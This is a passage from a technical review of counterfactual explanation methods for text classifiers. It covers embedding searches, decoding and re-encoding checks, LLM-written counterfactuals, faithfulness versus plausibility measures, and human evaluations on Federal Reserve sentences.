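Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, show that this happens with real encoders. They trained linear heads on the vectors from frozen encoders for images, texts and image-text pairs, then ran the same search on each head. The search starts from the original vector and moves in steps that raise the score of the second most likely class, staying within a set radius $\tau$ of the starting point. It stops when the predicted class changes or the steps run out.

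To explain the results, they calculate two quantities for every vector $z$. The first estimates how far away the boundary is. If $g(z)$ is the gap between the scores of the two most likely classes, then

$$d_{\text{bd}}(z) \approx \frac{|g(z)|}{\lVert \nabla g(z) \rVert}.$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. In the two-dimensional example from the start, the first quantity is $2/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.89$, the exact distance to the boundary. The second quantity, $r_k(z)$, is the distance from $z$ to the $k$-th nearest example of the target class, usually with $k = 20$. It measures how well the data support a move to that class, and a small value means that many real examples of the class are close by.

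In the central experiment, the heads used the same encoder and training procedure and differed only in their random initial weights. The table shows how much accuracy and success rate varied between heads, in percentage points.

| Data | Encoder | Range of accuracy | Range of success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | BERT | 0 | 33 |
| IMDB film reviews | DistilBERT | 1 | 19 |
| IMDB film reviews | RoBERTa | 1 | 10 |
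| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0 | 6 |
| Film posters and plots | ViT + RoBERTa | 2 | 59 |

Changing only BERT's starting weights shifted the share of film reviews with a nearby counterfactual embedding by up to 33 points, with no visible change in accuracy. Accuracy was less stable with another encoder on chest X-rays, where it varied by 14 points.

A linear head with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so otherwise identical heads trained from different starting points probably differ because training stopped early. Longer training might narrow these ranges, but developers routinely stop early and could also change the penalty. When Gemou and colleagues varied the penalty, the average distance to the boundary changed, and the success rate fell as that distance grew, while accuracy again stayed nearly the same.

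Success rates also differed between encoders with similar accuracy. BERT and RoBERTa were equally accurate on film reviews, but their success rates differed by 19 points. Two image encoders for handwritten digits differed by 65 points in success rate and one point in accuracy. These gaps are harder to interpret because all encoders had the same radius $\tau$. If one encoder's vectors are typically longer or more spread out than another's, the same radius allows a smaller relative change. Varying the heads on a single encoder avoids this problem.

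On unseen examples, distance to the boundary predicted the search's success far better than accuracy or loss did, and adding local support improved the predictions further. The first result follows almost directly from the arithmetic of the search. With a linear head, the search moves in a straight line and succeeds whenever the radius and number of steps are large enough to close the gap in scores. The positions of other examples don't affect this outcome, so support can help predict success only because it tends to correlate with the gap or because it compensates for a crude prediction formula.

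It is more important for judging where a successful search has ended. Gemou and colleagues call a flip *supported* if it reaches a region with enough examples of the target class, and across datasets the rate of supported flips closely followed the overall success rate. This is some evidence that most flips weren't wild, but the measure would not detect the perturbation in the invented example. For a negative review at (−1, 0), the absurd shift in the second coordinate lengthens the distance by less than 1%. Gemou and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be sensitive to anisotropy.

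To improve the search itself, they add both ideas to its objective:

$$\ell_{\text{class}}(z_t) + \lambda_1 \lVert z_t - z \rVert + \lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{u} \lVert z_t - u \rVert^2.$$

The first two terms have the same roles as in Wachter and colleagues' formula, and the third pulls the current point $z_t$ towards its $k$ nearest examples $u$ of the target class. The step size is proportional to the typical value of $r_k$, and the radius is proportional to the typical distance to the boundary.

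For an image of an 8, the plain search failed to reach the class "3" and stopped at a distance of 11.3 from the examples of that class. The new search changed the class and ended at a distance of 6.1 from them. It also succeeded on a second digit where the plain search had failed, and on a few examples from other datasets, including text. These results are promising, but they come from selected cases and are not averaged over a test set. The step size and radius also changed along with the objective, so it is unclear how much the pull towards real examples contributed.

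Gemou and colleagues print the nearest training example of the target class beside each end point to show what kind of input that point resembles. They stress that these examples are not counterfactuals.

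## Does the prediction still change once the vector has become text?

A search may end at a counterfactual embedding that the classifier's head assigns to the target class and that has many real examples nearby. Almost certainly, no text has exactly that embedding. The classifier will therefore compute a slightly different vector for the text the reader sees, and the prediction may change back to the original class.

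### Texts are isolated points

BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, and each can be one of about 30,000, so there are around $10^{2292}$ possible texts. The encoder computes only one vector for each text, so the texts' vectors form a finite set of isolated points, which takes up no volume in the continuous embedding space. An optimised vector can have any value in each of its 768 coordinates, so it would match a text's vector only by chance. Rounding makes no practical difference, because with 32 bits per coordinate a computer can store about $10^{7398}$ different vectors, and at most one in $10^{5100}$ of these belongs to a text.

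Isolated points can still lie close together, so the distance to the nearest text matters more. Short texts leave a lot of empty space. Splitting each of the 768 coordinates into a high half and a low half gives about $10^{231}$ compartments, but there are only about $10^{89}$ texts of twenty tokens, most of them gibberish. Real embeddings vary mainly along far fewer directions, so texts are less sparse in the region where they occur, but nothing keeps a plain gradient search in that region.

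### Every text has its own vector

Inverting the model exactly might solve the problem, and this is possible in a limited sense. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, in models such as GPT-2 that read from left to right, with probability one no two different prompts give the same vector at the last token.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. Because this function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore fall outside this set with probability one, and so do the trained weights, because gradient descent cannot map a region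 with volume into a set with none. They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no two prompts with the same vector.

The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt one token at a time by trying candidates until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without error, in an average of 28 seconds each.

The theorem shows that every text has its own vector, but it doesn't provide a text for a counterfactual embedding. A counterfactual search needs a text for every vector, which is impossible with finitely many texts. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a strictly invertible function must also reach every point in its target space and that language models are invertible only in a sense restricted to certain inputs.

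Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT still finds the right token if noise moves the vector by less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates' vectors at that position. This tolerance doesn't help with counterfactuals, because SIPIT returns the original text if a search moves the vectors by less than that amount, and the guarantee no longer holds if the search moves them further. SIPIT also needs the vectors from every position, whereas a sentence embedding is a single vector.

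### How large a miss the flip can survive

For a linear head, we can calculate how closely the decoded text has to match. Let $z'$ be the counterfactual embedding and $e$ the vector that the encoder computes for the decoded text. The two scores differ by

$$s(e) - s(z') = w \cdot (e - z'),$$

which is never larger in size than $\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert e - z' \rVert$. Let the margin $m$ be the amount by which the score of $z'$ has passed zero. The decoded text is certain to keep the target class if

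$$\lVert e - z' \rVert < \frac{m}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

In the two-dimensional example from the start, $m = 0.5$ and $\lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$, so the safe radius, which is the distance from $z'$ to the boundary, is about 0.22. The nearest text, A, is 0.50 away, so even a perfect decoder could not produce a text within the safe radius. Outside the radius, the prediction may or may not stay flipped. Decoding to A reverses the flip, while decoding to B, which is 0.57 away, preserves it.

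A larger margin gives a larger safe radius but moves the counterfactual further from the original. With a linear head, the distance from the original to $z'$ is the distance to the boundary plus the safe radius. To tolerate a miss of 0.5, the search would have to continue to a score of about −1.12, at the point (−0.25, 1.12), which is 1.39 from the original, compared with 1.12 before. B is then the nearest text, 0.32 away, so the flip is safe, but B is more than twice as far from the original as A (1.66 against 0.71).

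Language models that write counterfactuals directly face a similar trade-off. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) had models explain their own predictions with counterfactuals. The inputs existed both as text and as table rows, which made the size of a change easy to measure. The counterfactuals were usually valid but changed the input far more than necessary.

If the miss pointed in a random direction, the condition would be much too strict, because only the part of the miss along $w$ affects the score. In 768 dimensions, that part is typically about 1/28 of the miss's length. A miss of 0.5 would then typically change the score by about 0.04, and a margin of 0.5 would be more than enough.

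A decoder's misses are systematic, because its output is always a text and so its vector lies where texts occur. In the invented example of an adversarial perturbation, the shortest path from the review at (2, 0) reached the boundary at (1.92, −0.38), and no real review has a second coordinate near −0.38. If the decoder preserves the first coordinate, its text will land near (1.92, 0) and score about 1.92, almost the same as the original's score of 2. Decoding has then undone the change in the second coordinate, which is what brought the review to the boundary. Going a little further past the boundary wouldn't help, because the extra distance would also be mostly in the second coordinate.

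Lemberger and Saillenfest set a more demanding standard. They expect *any* classifier, including one that predicts the altered concept, to treat a counterfactual vector like the genuine counterfactual text most of the time. For linear classifiers, the error must be small in every direction that some classifier might use. Their own vectors did not meet this standard with the mood classifier, even though no decoder was involved.

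If the head isn't linear, its slope varies, but the condition still holds if we replace $\lVert w \rVert$ with the steepest slope on the line between $z'$ and $e$. If that slope is 10, a margin of 0.5 allows a miss of only 0.05. We can calculate an upper limit for the slope from the head's weights, but it is often so high that the safe radius is too small to be useful. The target class may also occupy only a small region of the space, in which case a longer step could overshoot it. It is much easier to test the finished text than to bound the error.

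### Running the text through the classifier

The re-encoding check has to start from the text exactly as the reader will see it, because the tokenizer may split it into different word pieces from those the decoder produced. Running the classifier once takes little compute compared with generating the text.

When a text fails, the usual remedy is to generate more candidates and keep one that passes. CLOSS doesn't need this extra step because it already tests real text during its search. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

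$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 0.13$, five attempts give a 50% chance and 22 give a 95% chance.

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Cynthia Liem used this remedy on central-bank sentences in a 2025 comparison. They generated up to five candidates per sentence with each of three methods. They kept the highest-scoring candidate among those that reached the target class, or a random one if none did. PPLM, which changes a language model's internal vectors and decodes the result, succeeded for 51% of the sentences. RELITC, which masks and refills words, succeeded for 74%, and Polyjuice for 34%.

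If PPLM produced five candidates for each sentence, the average success rate of a single candidate could be as low as 13%. It was probably higher, because some sentences are easier than others, which makes repeated attempts less useful. Decoding doesn't cause all of these failures, since PPLM steers generation with its own small classifier, which can disagree with the one being explained.

### Five methods on one classifier

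McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, ran five methods on the same BERT classifiers. They used 1,000 examples each from SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, and QNLI, the question-answering task on which Pope and Fern tested CLOSS. HotFlip and CLOSS replace words using the classifier's gradient. Polyjuice rewrites the text with a fine-tuned GPT-2.

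The other two methods are versions of FIZLE, in which a large language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, writes the counterfactual. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) describes both. The naive version gives the model the original and target labels and asks it to change the text as little as possible. The guided version first asks the model to list important words, then to edit as few of them as possible.

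The table shows the flip rate, the similarity to the original measured by characters or words edited (1 means identical), and the median perplexity under GPT-2 (lower is better).

| Method | SST-2: flip rate, similarity, perplexity | QNLI: flip rate, similarity, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63%, 0.86, 653 | 88%, 0.92, 132 |
| CLOSS | 96%, 0.75, 489 | 99%, 0.95, 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35%, 0.53, 139 | 39%, 0.69, 80 |
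| FIZLE, naive | 88%, 0.70, 277 | 42%, 0.77, 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85%, 0.72, 312 | 26%, 0.85, 80 |

McAleese and Keane conclude that methods with access to the gradient reliably change the prediction, while language models write more natural text but often fail to change the prediction. They recommend combining the two.

The QNLI results fit this conclusion well, but on SST-2 both versions of FIZLE flipped more predictions than HotFlip. A language model can make a film review negative without help, but it is less likely to identify the cues this classifier uses on QNLI.

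The evidence on writing quality is weaker because it consists only of perplexity, which disagreed with readers' ratings in Dobiczek's comparison. PPLM had by far the best perplexity (37, against 101 for RELITC), but lay readers rated its fluency lowest, at 2.9 out of 5 against 3.4 for each of the other two methods.

The high flip rates may not be due to the gradient. HotFlip and CLOSS test many edited texts on the classifier and stop when one changes the class, while FIZLE writes a single text without testing it. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the gradient from the benefit of testing. McAleese and Keane also ran the version of CLOSS that doesn't optimise embeddings, so its results are not evidence for searching in embedding space.

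### The gradient or the check

Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025) later tested the two kinds of help separately in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*. They gave three language models the same task with different information from a BERT classifier. In one version, the prompt listed the 25% of words with the largest gradients. In another, the language model wrote several candidates without that list, and the researchers kept the one closest to the original among those that changed the class. The table shows the flip rates on SNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences are related. The language model had ten attempts.

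| Help from the classifier | Llama-3.1 (8B) | Llama-2 (7B) | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% | 50% |
| Important words in the prompt | 40% | 40% | 44% |
| Check on ten candidates | 84% | 70% | 75% |
| Both | 73% | 65% | 63% |

The check greatly increased the flip rate for all three models, and the list of important words lowered it slightly. The models changed 70% to 75% of the listed words, but sometimes they replaced a word with a synonym or deleted it, which left the class unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the words that led to the original prediction aren't necessarily the ones to change to reach another class.

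Choosing the closest successful candidate also made the edits smaller. With Llama-3.1, the average edit fell from 5.3 tokens to 3.7, and the grammar score hardly changed. The flip rate almost matched MiCE's 85%, and MiCE needs a specially trained editor. On IMDB film reviews, Llama-3.1 succeeded 93% of the time without the check, so the check could add little.

If the ten attempts per text were independent, a success rate of 45% per attempt would give 99.7% of the texts at least one success, but 16% had none. For some texts, evidently none of the rewrites that the language model tends to produce will succeed, so further sampling from the same prompt will help little.

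### Trying again with feedback

Some methods revise the failed text instead of making independent attempts. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) has a language model write a counterfactual, runs the classifier on it, and sends failures back with feedback for up to five revisions. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words, or the language model's own criticism. The table compares iFlip's flip rates with those of three other methods, all using Llama-3.3-70B to write the texts and BERT as the classifier. CGG is the method of Nguyen and colleagues that lists important words in the prompt, and Causal What-Ifs revises its texts without feedback from the classifier.

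| Method | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, naive | 92% | 42% | 40% | 53% |
| CGG | 89% | 53% | 31% | 27% |
| Causal What-Ifs | 92% | 64% | 37% | 42% |
| iFlip, written criticism | >99% | 90% | 57% | 68% |

Here too, most of the improvement over single attempts seems to come from checking and retrying. With a smaller language model, OLMo2-7B, iFlip's average flip rate over the four tasks was 75% when it revised failed texts without any feedback. Giving it lists of important words, found by four different methods, produced rates of 75% to 79%. Lists of random words raised the rate to 80%, and only the classifier's confidence did slightly better, at 81%. Feedback may generally help, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but these averages don't suggest that lists of important words help more than lists of random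 ones.

The prompt matters too. On film reviews, OLMo2-7B needed 0.13 revisions per text on average, so at least 87% of its first drafts must have passed. With FIZLE's prompt, the same model changed the class only 59% of the time.

Checking and retrying takes computing time. For the news items, iFlip with OLMo2-7B ran for 7.3 hours on one graphics card with the classifier's confidence as feedback, and for 17.9 hours with written criticism. Retrying also makes the counterfactuals less similar to the originals, and similarity falls faster after the fourth revision. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest stopping after three or four revisions when staying close to the original is important. Stopping at the first success is also important, because further revisions sometimes changed the class back.

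A text that passes the check with one classifier may fail it with another. iFlip's news counterfactuals from the table flipped 90% of BERT's predictions but only 78% of RoBERTa's. On SNLI, FIZLE's edits to the first sentence flipped 40% of BERT's predictions and 76% of RoBERTa's. A low flip rate can therefore be due as much to the classifier as to the method that produced the text, and anyone who retrains the classifier has to run the check again.

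## Does readable text still describe the classifier?

A text that passes the re-encoding check shows only that the classifier assigns that text to the target class. Many other texts would usually pass too, and a reader could draw very different conclusions from them. Suppose a sentiment classifier calls "Great hotel, and the staff were kind" positive. It calls both "Awful hotel, and the staff were rude" and "Great motel, and the staff were kind" negative, the second because most motels in its training data had bad reviews. Both negative texts are valid, fluent counterfactuals. A reader who saw only the first would conclude that the classifier judges reviews much as people do, and would miss the fault that the second reveals.

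A language model told to make the review negative will almost always write the first. The prompts in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* include the classifier's prediction but nothing else about it, so the procedure works with any classifier. Two classifiers that make the same prediction for a text would therefore get the same prompt and, apart from random variation, the same explanation, however differently they worked.

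### Plausible first or faithful first

Researchers who put plausibility first have good reasons. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) argue against putting plausibility first, but they cite evidence that plausible counterfactuals tend to remain valid when the model or data change, and that they respect causal relations between features. Altmeyer's thesis adds another reason, based on simulations of people who follow a counterfactual's advice. If loan applicants make only the smallest change that flips the decision, and the bank retrains its model on the results, the classifier gets worse and the bank takes on more credit risk. Methods that aim for plausibility caused less of this damage.

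These methods often use a helper model, such as the autoencoder in REVISE. Altmeyer and colleagues object that the helper, rather than the classifier, then determines what a realistic member of the target class looks like. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits with over 90% accuracy, then used three methods to alter an image of a 9 so that the network would classify it as a 7. Wachter and colleagues' search returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A method that reduces the model's uncertainty returned something like an adversarial example, and REVISE returned a much more convincing 7. The network classified all three as sevens with high confidence. Someone who saw only REVISE's image would not learn that the network also classifies an almost unchanged 9 as a 7.

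In the thesis, Altmeyer calls this "whitewashing" an untrustworthy model and recommends explanations that are "faithful first, plausible second". If the faithful explanations look absurd, developers should improve the model instead of looking for nicer explanations.

The argument from loan applicants is weaker for text, because nobody has to change themselves to match the altered review. But some people want to act on a counterfactual text. The survey that Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem gave to central-bank staff introduces the topic with a writer who wants her text to sound positive, but a sentiment model doesn't classify it that way. She needs a plausible rewrite that flips the class, and it hardly matters to her whether a helper model chose the words, whereas an auditor of the same model needs to find out about the motels.

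### Measuring what a classifier has learned

Altmeyer and colleagues define plausibility and faithfulness with probability distributions. A counterfactual is plausible if it could have been drawn from $p(x \mid y')$, the distribution of real cases in the target class $y'$. It is faithful if it could have been drawn from $p_\theta(x \mid y')$, the distribution that the classifier's parameters $\theta$ imply. Validity is a much weaker requirement, since all three images of a seven were valid.

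An ordinary classifier doesn't generate examples, but its scores can serve as a guide to what it treats as typical of a class. Let the energy $E(x \mid y')$ be minus the raw score of the target class, so that low energy means a high score. To draw a sample, Altmeyer and colleagues start from a random input and repeat

$$x_{j+1} = x_j - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla E(x_j \mid y') + \epsilon\, r_j.$$

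The gradient term raises the target score, the random noise $r_j$ keeps the samples varied, and $\epsilon$ sets the step size. The samples should resemble sevens if the classifier has learned what sevens look like, but they may look like static if the classifier is fragile.

The same formula then measures both properties:

$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \text{dist}(x', s).$$

The result is the *implausibility* of the counterfactual $x'$ if $S$ contains real cases of the target class, and its *unfaithfulness* if $S$ contains the samples drawn from the classifier. Lower values are better for both.

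Average distance doesn't quite fit the definitions, though. They count a real member of the target class as perfectly plausible, yet a point at the centre of the class gets a better score. In the earlier example with 768 independent coordinates, a typical member is on average 39.2 away from the others, while the centre is only 27.7 away.

Their search method, ECCCo, adds two terms to Wachter and colleagues' objective:

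$$\text{loss}(f(x'), y') + \lambda_1\, \text{distance}(x, x') + \lambda_2\, E(x' \mid y') + \lambda_3\, \Omega(x').$$

The energy term moves the counterfactual towards inputs that the classifier treats as typical of the target class. The last term uses conformal prediction, which calibrates the classifier on held-out cases and then lists every label that is plausible for an input at a chosen error rate. Ambiguous inputs get longer lists, which $\Omega$ penalises. Neither term requires a helper model.

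### Results on tables and images

The table shows results on California house prices for two groups of neural networks, ordinary classifiers and joint energy models. Joint energy models learn to generate realistic examples as well as to classify. ECCCo+ is a version of ECCCo that searches a compressed space with fewer dimensions.

| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness, implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness, implausibility |
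|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04, 1.13 | 1.71, 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96, 0.58 | 1.39, 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69, 1.94 | 1.40, 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88, 1.20 | 1.28, 0.60 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were equally plausible for the ordinary networks and the joint energy models, although the ordinary networks had learned much less about realistic data. This is consistent with the criticism that the plausibility comes from the helper. ECCCo's counterfactuals were the least plausible of the four for the ordinary networks but came close to REVISE's for the joint energy models, so their plausibility did reflect the difference between the two groups.

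The evidence for ECCCo's own faithfulness is weaker. Altmeyer acknowledges that ECCCo has a built-in advantage on this measure, because its energy term pushes counterfactuals towards the region the samples come from. The differences in faithfulness on handwritten digits were also tiny. For the simple network, unfaithfulness ranged from 0.243 for ECCCo to 0.248 for REVISE, while implausibility ranged from 0.301 for REVISE to 0.420 for ECCCo. Some of ECCCo's images looked more plausible than expected from their scores. Altmeyer would have preferred human judgements of plausibility, but the experiments produced millions of counterfactuals.

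### What the measures would need for text

To measure unfaithfulness for text, one would first have to sample texts that the classifier treats as typical of a class. The sampling formula adds small continuous steps, so in the space of token embeddings it ends up between words, like any other gradient search. In the space of sentence embeddings, a linear head causes a different problem. The energy is then $-(w \cdot z + b)$, where $w$ now points towards the target class, and its gradient is $-w$ everywhere. Every step therefore adds $\frac{\epsilon^2}{2} w$ plus noise, and the samples drift away for ever instead of settling. Some limit on the region would be necessary, and the samples would depend on where one set it. (Altmeyer and colleagues report that even on tables and images the energy term sometimes overshoots without enough regularisation.)

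A sampler could also work on real words by proposing random word changes. It would accept every change that lowers the energy, and accept a change that raises the energy by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta}$. For example, it would accept a change that raises the energy by 2 about 14% of the time. This method needs no gradient, but it has to run the classifier a great many times.

The samples would probably be incoherent. Training a sentiment classifier to separate good reviews from bad ones does not teach it to give lower scores to strings such as "awful refund worst worst". Every readable text would then be far from the samples, so the measure would hardly differ between readable counterfactuals. A language model could keep the samples fluent, but the measure was meant to exclude such a model.

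Choosing a distance is also difficult, because embedding distance reflects negation and numbers poorly. For images, Altmeyer and colleagues already replace Euclidean distance with a measure of structural similarity, and they concede that their measures may not suit all types of data.

The conformal term is easier to transfer, because it needs only the classifier's scores on a held-out set of texts. One could generate candidates with any method, then rank them by their energy and the length of their label lists. This would favour texts that the classifier scores as typical of the target class, but only among those the method wrote. If no candidate mentions a motel, the ranking can't reveal that problem.

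Developers could also change the classifier so that its faithful explanations become plausible. Altmeyer's counterfactual training generates faithful counterfactuals during training and penalises the classifier when they differ from real examples of the target class. He reports more plausible explanations and better resistance to adversarial attacks, without a loss of accuracy. These results come mostly from small networks, and the computation grows with the number of input dimensions. He concludes that counterfactual explanations for large language models need further work.

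### A test on central-bank sentences

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem compared generated text with human judgement on a specialist task, which was to label sentences from the Federal Reserve's speeches, meeting minutes and press conferences as hawkish, dovish or neutral. The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model, with a classifier head. The data contain 1,984 sentences for training and 494 for testing. Dobiczek's thesis gives the classifier's accuracy as 0.71, which is modest, since half of the test sentences are neutral and labelling every sentence neutral would score about 0.5.

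The researchers drew a random target class for each sentence and took five candidates each from Polyjuice, which rewrites the sentence, PPLM, which continues a prefix of it, and RELITC, which refills masked words. They chose the candidate with the highest target score to keep the explanation as faithful to the classifier as possible.

Native English speakers rated the fluency of three counterfactuals for each of 100 sentences from 1 to 5. Each counterfactual received five ratings, for a total of 1,500. Nine employees of three central banks rated both fluency and plausibility for five of these sentences. Unlike the lay raters, they knew the original and target classes. They had to judge plausibility by whether a text resembled real data, had the sentiment of the target class, and contained changes that suited the field.

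| Measure | Polyjuice | PPLM | RELITC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 91 | 37 | 101 |
| Edit distance (lower is closer) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Implausibility (lower is better) | 33.6 | 32.2 | 33.3 |
| Faithfulness score (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Fluency, lay raters, 100 sentences | 3.40 | 2.86 | 3.43 |
| Fluency, lay raters, the experts' five sentences | 3.44 | 2.48 | 3.96 |
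| Fluency, experts | 3.45 | 2.26 | 3.90 |
| Plausibility, experts | 2.45 | 1.83 | 2.12 |

Experts and lay raters agreed closely about the fluency of the same sentences, so lay raters can probably judge fluency even for specialist texts. Plausibility was poor. Every method scored below 3, the score for a text that has several mistakes but still conveys the right sentiment.

The expert averages come from only five counterfactuals per method. If we treat these as independent samples, RELITC's lead over PPLM in fluency (1.64 points) is almost five times its standard error. Polyjuice's lead over RELITC in plausibility (0.33) is only about as large as its standard error, so their order could easily reverse with another five sentences.

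### Automatic measures against human judgement

A likely reason PPLM had the best perplexity, despite its poor ratings, is that predictable words lower perplexity. PPLM is designed to choose words that a language model assigns high probability. It also often stops mid-sentence, which human readers notice at once but which adds no improbable word. GPT-2 both generates PPLM's text and computes the perplexity, but this overlap is a less likely explanation, because PPLM remained far ahead when Dobiczek and colleagues repeated the calculation with OPT, another language model, and with a GPT-2 trained further on financial texts.

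Edit distance was the only automatic measure that correlated with the fluency ratings. The researchers tested it on both characters and sentence structure, with nearly the same result. Texts with larger edits received lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.21 for the lay raters and −0.56 for the experts. The correlations for perplexity were −0.06 and 0.12, and neither was significant.

However, Dobiczek's thesis found no significant correlation within individual methods. The overall pattern seems to arise mainly because PPLM makes the largest changes and produces the least fluent text. Edit distance may therefore help compare methods, but these results don't support using it to choose between two texts from the same method. Nor do they show that experts generally prefer small edits, since Polyjuice changed about twice as much as RELITC and still received a higher plausibility rating.

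No automatic measure correlated significantly with the plausibility ratings. PPLM had the best implausibility score, which averages distances in the classifier's last layer, but the experts ranked it last. All three methods scored between 32 and 34, with standard deviations of about 4, so the score hardly distinguished them. This result is discouraging for applying the measures of Altmeyer and colleagues to text. The cause could be the averaging, the embedding space or the classifier, and Dobiczek suspects that a poorly fitted classifier may have overlapping classes in its embedding space.

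### What the experts objected to

The experts left 50 comments. The methods had to make dovish a neutral sentence that ends with "the expansion in economic activity is still robust". Polyjuice produced "the information was not suggests that the expansion in economic activity is still robust". PPLM replaced the ending with a remark about securities "not covered by the exchange act", and one expert complained that the link to the state of the economy was gone. RELITC produced "the impact of the response is still robust", which experts called unclear or vague in all three of the printed comments.

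More than half of the comments on Polyjuice were about irrelevant changes, including complaints that the tone had not changed at all. The main complaint about PPLM was unfinished sentences. Experts also objected to misused technical terms from both PPLM and RELITC. One found it odd that PPLM used "subdued" for something at a three-year high. According to three comments, RELITC's changes may have pushed the sentence towards the wrong class, for example by making it more hawkish instead of more dovish.

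Dobiczek and colleagues mostly treat such results as faults of the methods. But if a vague phrase about "the impact of the response" flips the classifier, a faithful explanation should show this, even if a central banker finds the text implausible. Dobiczek's thesis notes that the classifier may be so noisy that even an adversarial-looking edit changes the label. An expert's complaint that the tone hasn't changed is therefore useful evidence about the classifier if the text flipped the class, but only confirms that the method failed if it didn't. The averages combine both kinds of text, so we can't tell how much of the low plausibility is due to the classifier.

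Some of PPLM's low ratings come from the set-up, because the researchers limited its output to 25 tokens, which can cut a sentence off. PPLM also stands in for all methods that change latent vectors and decode the result. But GYC starts by reconstructing the original text, which should prevent many of PPLM's changes of subject, and CLOSS searches the classifier's own embeddings. PPLM's low ratings are therefore weak evidence against either method, or against inverting an altered sentence embedding.

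The researchers name their use of a single dataset as a limitation. Results from an earlier benchmark showed a different relationship between minimal changes and human ratings. The researchers attribute this difference to their specialist field, where fewer simple changes seem plausible.

### GPT-4o without access to the classifier

Dobiczek and colleagues tested how well a strong helper model could do alone by giving GPT-4o a sentence, examples from the original and target classes, and instructions to make at most five changes. In one case, GPT-4o turned a dovish sentence, in which inflation was low and might "edge down a little further", into a neutral one in which inflation was "stable" and "might fluctuate somewhat".

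On 25 sentences, with five attempts per sentence, GPT-4o flipped the class 88% of the time, compared with 80% for RELITC. Its edits were about twice as large as RELITC's (0.29 against 0.13). The researchers thought GPT-4o's writing was the best of the four methods, though the experts did not evaluate it. The researchers conclude that such a generator is useful for producing text but is likely to introduce its own biases instead of explaining the classifier.

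GPT-4o also had the highest faithfulness score, 0.36 against 0.32 for RELITC, although it had no input from the classifier. The score is a simplified alternative to the unfaithfulness measure from ECCCo, and the researchers suspect that it depends too heavily on the success rate. It is also unstable, since RELITC scored 0.54 on the full test set with a success rate of 0.74, but only 0.32 on the 25 sentences with a slightly higher success rate. So neither RELITC's lead in the main table nor GPT-4o's lead on the 25 sentences is good evidence of greater faithfulness.

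The classifier has some influence, because its scores determine which of the five attempts the reader sees. But the choice is probably limited to changes that a well-read person would expect to alter the tone of a Federal Reserve statement.

### Can people predict the classifier better?

Quality ratings can't show whether an explanation describes the classifier. *CounterEval*, a dataset used in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), contains 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals for tabular data on eight qualities, such as trust and completeness. That is far more than the nine experts and five sentences, but the ratings still measure what people think of an explanation.

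In Wang and colleagues' study of iFlip, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 6 whether a counterfactual text contains enough information to justify its new label. The instructions include a business report whose predicted class changes to "Sports" when "this quarter" becomes "this sports quarter". Most people would presumably find this a poor justification, but it describes the classifier well because it shows that one misplaced word can outweigh the rest of the sentence.

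A more direct test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets this out in two phases. Let $x$ be the original input, $y$ the model's answer, $e$ the explanation and $x_{\text{new}}$ an altered input. A predictor $P$ first guesses the model's answer to the altered input without the explanation, then with it:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x_{\text{new}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{new}}).$$

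In a two-phase test, a predictor guesses the classifier's answer first without the explanation and then with it. The explanation is useful to the extent that the second guess is right more often. Without the first guess, we would wrongly credit the explanation for answers the predictor could have guessed from general knowledge, which is often possible. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a two-phase experiment with both people and language models as predictors, though the explanations are a model's verbal accounts of its own answers rather than counterfactual texts.

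*Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models as predictors, ranging from the fairly small Gemma-3-12B to the much stronger Opus 4.8. Before two Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations did not improve the predictions. After training, their explanations helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because they made confident, specific, and often wrong claims about what would change the Qwen models' behaviour.

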